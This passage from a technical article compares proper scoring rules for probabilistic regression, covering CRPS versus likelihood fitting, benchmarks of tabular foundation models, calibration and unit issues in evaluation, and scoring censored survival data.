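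The true conditional distribution may have no spread. The simulators that Greenbury and colleagues used to test CRPS-trained networks are deterministic, so each starting state has essentially one correct outcome. The networks' predictions still need spread because the networks learn from limited data and don't reproduce the simulator exactly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the CRPS would shrink the spread to zero.

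Romain Pic and colleagues showed in 2023 that, measured by the CRPS, the best achievable error in predicting a whole distribution shrinks with the number of cases at a rate of the same order as for single-value prediction. Predicting a distribution might seem to need far more data than predicting a mean, and Waghmare and Ziegel, who report the result, call it surprising. Simple methods achieve the rate, such as averaging the outcomes of the most similar past cases.

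### Fitting by the logarithmic score or by the CRPS

If the chosen family contains the true distribution, fitting with either score converges to it as the data grow. The scores differ in how much data the fit needs and in which distribution it converges to when the family does not contain the true one.

Maximum likelihood, the fit by logarithmic score, is the more efficient method when the family is right. Suppose the responses are normal with standard deviation 1, and let z = y − μ be the error of the predicted mean μ. As μ rises, the CRPS changes at the rate 1 − 2Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. At the true mean this slope has variance 1/3, and its average rate of change is 1/√π. The standard formula for the variance of such an estimate, with n cases, is the first number divided by the square of the second, over n:

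(1/3) ÷ (1/π) ÷ n = 1.047/n

Maximum likelihood estimates the mean with variance 1/n, so fitting by CRPS needs about 5% more cases to do equally well. For the standard deviation, it needs 24% more.

The slope also limits an outlier's influence on the fitted mean because it always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the slope of the logarithmic score, −z, is unbounded. The table shows how each score behaves with unlimited data in three cases where a normal distribution with constant parameters is the wrong model.

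| True responses | Fit by logarithmic score | Fit by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1, but 1% are faulty readings of 50 | Mean 0.50, standard deviation 5.07 | Mean 0.02, standard deviation 1.02 |
| Exponential rainfall with mean 5 mm | Mean 5.0, standard deviation 5.0 | Mean 4.2, standard deviation 3.9 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 in half of the cases and 3 in the rest | Mean 0, standard deviation 2.24 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1.88 |

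In the first row, the CRPS fit is more useful, provided the readings really are faulty. In the second row, the same property is a disadvantage. More than 15 mm of rain falls in 5.0% of the true cases. The normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood gives this a probability of 2.3%, and the one fitted by CRPS gives it only 0.3%, because it follows the bulk of the data and is little affected by the long tail. Both also put about 15% of their probability on negative rainfall, so the better remedy is a different family of distributions.

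The third row is model B again. If it were fitted by CRPS, its constant standard deviation would be 1.88 instead of 2.24, and its 90% intervals would contain 85% of the responses. The CRPS generally favours a narrower compromise. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that if a forecast has the right shape but the wrong scale, the CRPS penalises it more for being too wide by some factor than for being too narrow by the same factor.

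The divergence of the CRPS, ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, is exactly twice as large when a forecast doubles the true spread as when it halves it. Measuring everything in units half as large doubles the divergence, so predicting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 gives twice the divergence of predicting 1 when the truth is ½. The divergence is also symmetric, so predicting 1 when the truth is ½ gives the same value as predicting ½ when the truth is 1. The larger penalty for doubling the spread is why the narrower of the two forecasts that Du compared received the better CRPS.

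The logarithmic score usually favours the wider forecast instead, as it did in Du's comparison of normal forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues show that it also does so for exponential, Laplace and Weibull distributions, among others, but not for the inverse gamma distribution. Both scores penalise an error in the mean equally in either direction, as long as the distribution is symmetric.

These asymmetries affect the rankings of real forecasters. In forecasts collected by the U.S. Covid-19 Forecast Hub, Buchweitz and colleagues found that teams with relatively wide distributions generally ranked the same or higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while teams with narrow distributions generally ranked the same or lower. One team in the top ten fell from fourth under the logarithmic score to eighth under the CRPS, and another rose from sixth to second. The same pattern appeared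 in the M5 competition, in which teams forecast retail sales.

The logarithmic score is a good choice for fitting a flexible model to clean data when small probabilities matter. The CRPS is safer when some of the data may be faulty, and it is often the only practical choice for models that produce samples. It helps to check the width of the prediction intervals after fitting, because they tend to be too narrow with the CRPS and are often too wide with maximum likelihood (the logarithmic score).

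### Benchmarks of models for data tables

Until recently, large comparisons of regression methods judged them almost entirely by RMSE and similar measures. This became harder to defend when the leading methods began to predict whole distributions. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks trained once on a large number of tables, many of them artificial. The network then takes a new table of inputs and responses, along with the inputs of the cases to predict, and returns predictions without further training. TabPFN gives probabilities for many bins of the response, and the second version of TabICL gives quantiles.

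Two benchmarks of models' predicted distributions appeared in March 2026. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses 101 regression data sets, with responses such as house prices, bicycle rentals and concrete strength. It splits each data set into five parts and predicts each part from the other four, using at most 2,400 cases for training and 600 for testing. It ranks 51 models from best to worst on each data set, then averages the ranks. The table gives results as of 8 September 2026.

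| Model | Type | Mean rank by CRPS | By 90% interval score | By RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | Foundation model | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 25.7 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| CatBoost, quantiles | Gradient boosting | 36.6 | 40.9 | 33.7 |
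| NGBoost, normal | Gradient boosting | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |

With this many models and data sets, two mean ranks differ significantly in the benchmark's test only if they are more than about 8 apart. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 are 2 apart by RMSE, so a user might pick either. They are 10 apart by the interval score, and TabICLv2 is clearly better. NGBoost and CatBoost also switch order between RMSE and the interval score.

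The gap between foundation models and gradient boosting is large, but mean ranks exaggerate it. Twenty of the 51 entries are versions of one model, RealTabPFN-2.5, each fine-tuned on a different loss. They perform similarly, so a method that falls just behind one of them tends to fall behind all twenty. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 2,400 training cases may also slightly favour foundation models, because other methods gain more from larger tables. Rankings changed little when they varied the combined limit on training and test cases from 1,000 to 8,000, but even 8,000 is small for gradient boosting.

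In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) compared three foundation models with methods built to estimate distributions, from linear models to neural networks, on 39 data sets, using up to 20,000 cases. Their main measure was the quadratic score, ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y), where f is the predictive density. This is a continuous version of the Brier score. Without the integral, it would be twice the linear score, which is improper. The table gives mean ranks.

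| Cases available | Data sets | Foundation models | Best other method | Data sets on which a foundation model was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 2.2, 2.3 and 7.0 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 | 8.4 | 92% |
| 20,000 | 16 | 2.7, 2.9 and 3.4 | 4.4 | 75% |

The lead is widest at 1,000 cases and shrinks as the other methods get more data, but it doesn't always vanish. In a test of predicting a measure of galaxies' distance, TabPFN with 50,000 training cases beat every other method trained on all 500,000. The foundation models did less well on calibration. With large samples, some neural networks trained on the data set in question were better calibrated by some measures, so Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest recalibrating the foundation models' output. On one table with 384 inputs and 20,000 cases, both TabPFN versions ran out of memory on a consumer graphics card.

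### Training on one score and testing on another

If an evaluator has settled on a score, it seems natural to train on that score. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, found that this isn't always best. They continued the training of RealTabPFN-2.5 on various proper scores and tested every version on all of them. One group of scores was the β-energy score,

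E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

which equals the CRPS at β = 1 and approaches the squared error of the mean as β approaches 2. The exponent sets how much large errors count. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, and another is off by 2 on one fifteenth of the cases and exact elsewhere. At β = 0.2 their mean penalties are 0.63 and 0.08, so the second is far better. At β = 2 they are 0.01 and 0.27, and the first is.

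The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β used for testing, while versions trained with larger values often weren't the best at the value they were trained with. *ScoringBench* reports similar results. One version was trained on the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which adds up logarithmic scores over all thresholds as the CRPS adds up Brier scores. Its mean rank by the 90% interval score is 10.7, better than the 15.5 of the version trained on that interval score. It also beats the version trained on squared error when both are tested by RMSE, with a mean rank of 12.6 against 14.1.

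This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over all possible data. With a few thousand cases and limited training, the score also determines how noisy each adjustment is and which errors the network corrects first. Landsgesell and colleagues didn't separate these causes, and the differences between versions are small. Their advice is still sound. A developer can try several training scores and keep the one that does best on held-out data under the score that matters to the user.

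### Held-out data, units and calibration

A model must be scored on cases it wasn't fitted to. In Lindgren's simulation, the fitted model with changing variance had a better Dawid–Sebastiani score than the true model on the 20 points used for fitting (0.94 against 1.00, where lower is better), because it had adapted to the random variation in those points. On new points, the true model scored better.

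Five-fold cross-validation uses every case for testing once, but the five scores aren't independent because the models share most of their training data. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore average the five scores for each data set and treat the average as one observation. Within a data set, Lindgren compares two models by taking the difference between their scores on each case, as the Diebold–Mariano test does, and plots the differences against an input to show where a model fails.

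Averaging the CRPS across data sets brings back the problem of units. Suppose three models predict house prices and the strength of concrete in megapascals (MPa):

| Model | CRPS, house prices | CRPS, concrete | Mean of the raw scores | Mean rank | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | 3.0 MPa | 10,001.5 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| B | $21,000 | 2.0 MPa | 10,501 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| C | $28,000 | 4.0 MPa | 14,002 | 3 | −1.07 |

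The house prices almost entirely determine the mean of the raw scores. Ranks remove the units but also the size of the differences, so A and B tie. A z-score is a model's score minus the models' mean score on a data set, divided by their standard deviation, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. B then wins because its lead on concrete is larger, in standard deviations, than A's lead on houses. But a model's z-score also depends on which other models are included. If C's error on houses were $100,000, the standard deviation would be so large that A and B would have almost identical z-scores there. *ScoringBench* computes both ranks and z-scores, and they produce nearly the same order, with a mean correlation of about 0.97 across its measures.

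Besides the scores, the benchmark reports coverage, the average predicted standard deviation, and the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution. It averages the absolute coverage errors from the five parts, because otherwise a model whose 90% intervals contain 85% of the outcomes in one part and 95% in another would appear to have no coverage error. The benchmark also reports dispersion, which measures how much the predicted standard deviation varies between cases. Model B has zero dispersion, which is a warning sign if the errors are clearly larger for some inputs than for others. Checking coverage separately for different ranges of an input would reveal this problem.

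Calibration checks help to explain a score, but correcting calibration alone can make a model worse. When Landsgesell and colleagues applied conformal prediction to TabICLv2, its mean rank by CRPS worsened from 14.1 to 32.0, and its coverage didn't necessarily improve. TabICLv2 already produced distributions whose shape varied with the inputs, and the correction lost some of that information.

### Responses that nobody saw in full

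In medical studies the response is often the time until an event such as death. If a patient leaves the study after one year, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long, which statisticians call right-censoring. Excluding such patients would bias the results towards early deaths, so researchers have adapted the usual scores to include them.

One adaptation, the survival-CRPS, penalizes a forecast at each time x. If F(x) is the predicted probability of death by time x, the penalty is F(x)² for a patient known to be alive at x and (1 − F(x))² for one known to have died by then. A patient who left the study before x adds nothing, which makes the score improper. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of dying in the first year and a 20% chance of dying in the second, and half of the survivors leave after one year for unrelated reasons. By the end of the second year,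 on average, 30 patients are known to have died and 30 are known to be alive. The expected penalty at two years is therefore lowest for a forecast of 50%, although the true probability of death by then is 40%.

| | Followed for two years | Leave after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Die in the first year | 10 | 10 |
| Die in the second year | 10 | Not seen |
| Alive after two years | 30 | Not seen |

At two years, the score includes 30 deaths and 30 survivors but excludes the 40 patients who left the study alive before then. The total penalty for a predicted probability of death p is 30(1 − p)² + 30p², which is smallest at p = 50%, although the true chance of death is 40%. The best-scoring prediction is too high because patients who die early have less time to leave, so the score excludes a larger share of survivors than of deaths.

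The integrated Brier score, a common measure in survival analysis, is designed to correct this with weights. Half of the patients leave after the first year, so each outcome seen later counts twice. That gives 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 deaths and 2 × 30 = 60 survivors, and the best report is the correct 40%. But the weights must reflect each patient's chance of leaving. Suppose there are two groups of 100 such patients, and nobody leaves the first but half leave the second after a year. If the evaluator uses the same weight, 1/0.75, for both, the best reports are 37% for the first group and 45% for the second, though the true chance is 40% in both. A regression model fitted with this score would predict a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

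Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score are both improper, and Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that they are unsuitable for fitting or evaluation. This conclusion is clearly right for the survival-CRPS. The integrated Brier score can still work if the evaluator knows the correct weight for every patient, but this requires a good model of which patients leave the study, in addition to the model being tested.

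Rindt and colleagues also proved that the classical likelihood for censored data is proper, and proposed a practical way to fit flexible models with it. The penalty is −log f(y) for a death at time y and −log(1 − F(c)) for a patient last seen alive at time c. The censored likelihood score for extremes has the same form, but there the evaluator chooses which outcomes to censor. In the example, 20 of 100 patients die in the first year. Of the 40 still under observation after that, 10 (25%) die in the second. The best report for death within two years is therefore 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%, and the likelihood needs no weights.

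In 2023, Yanagisawa added proper versions of the Brier score and the ranked probability score as alternatives to the likelihood. The likelihood is proper only if, given the inputs, when a patient leaves the study is independent of when they die. If patients leave because their health is declining in ways the inputs don't record, we can't determine from the data alone how long they lived, and no scoring rule can correct for this.
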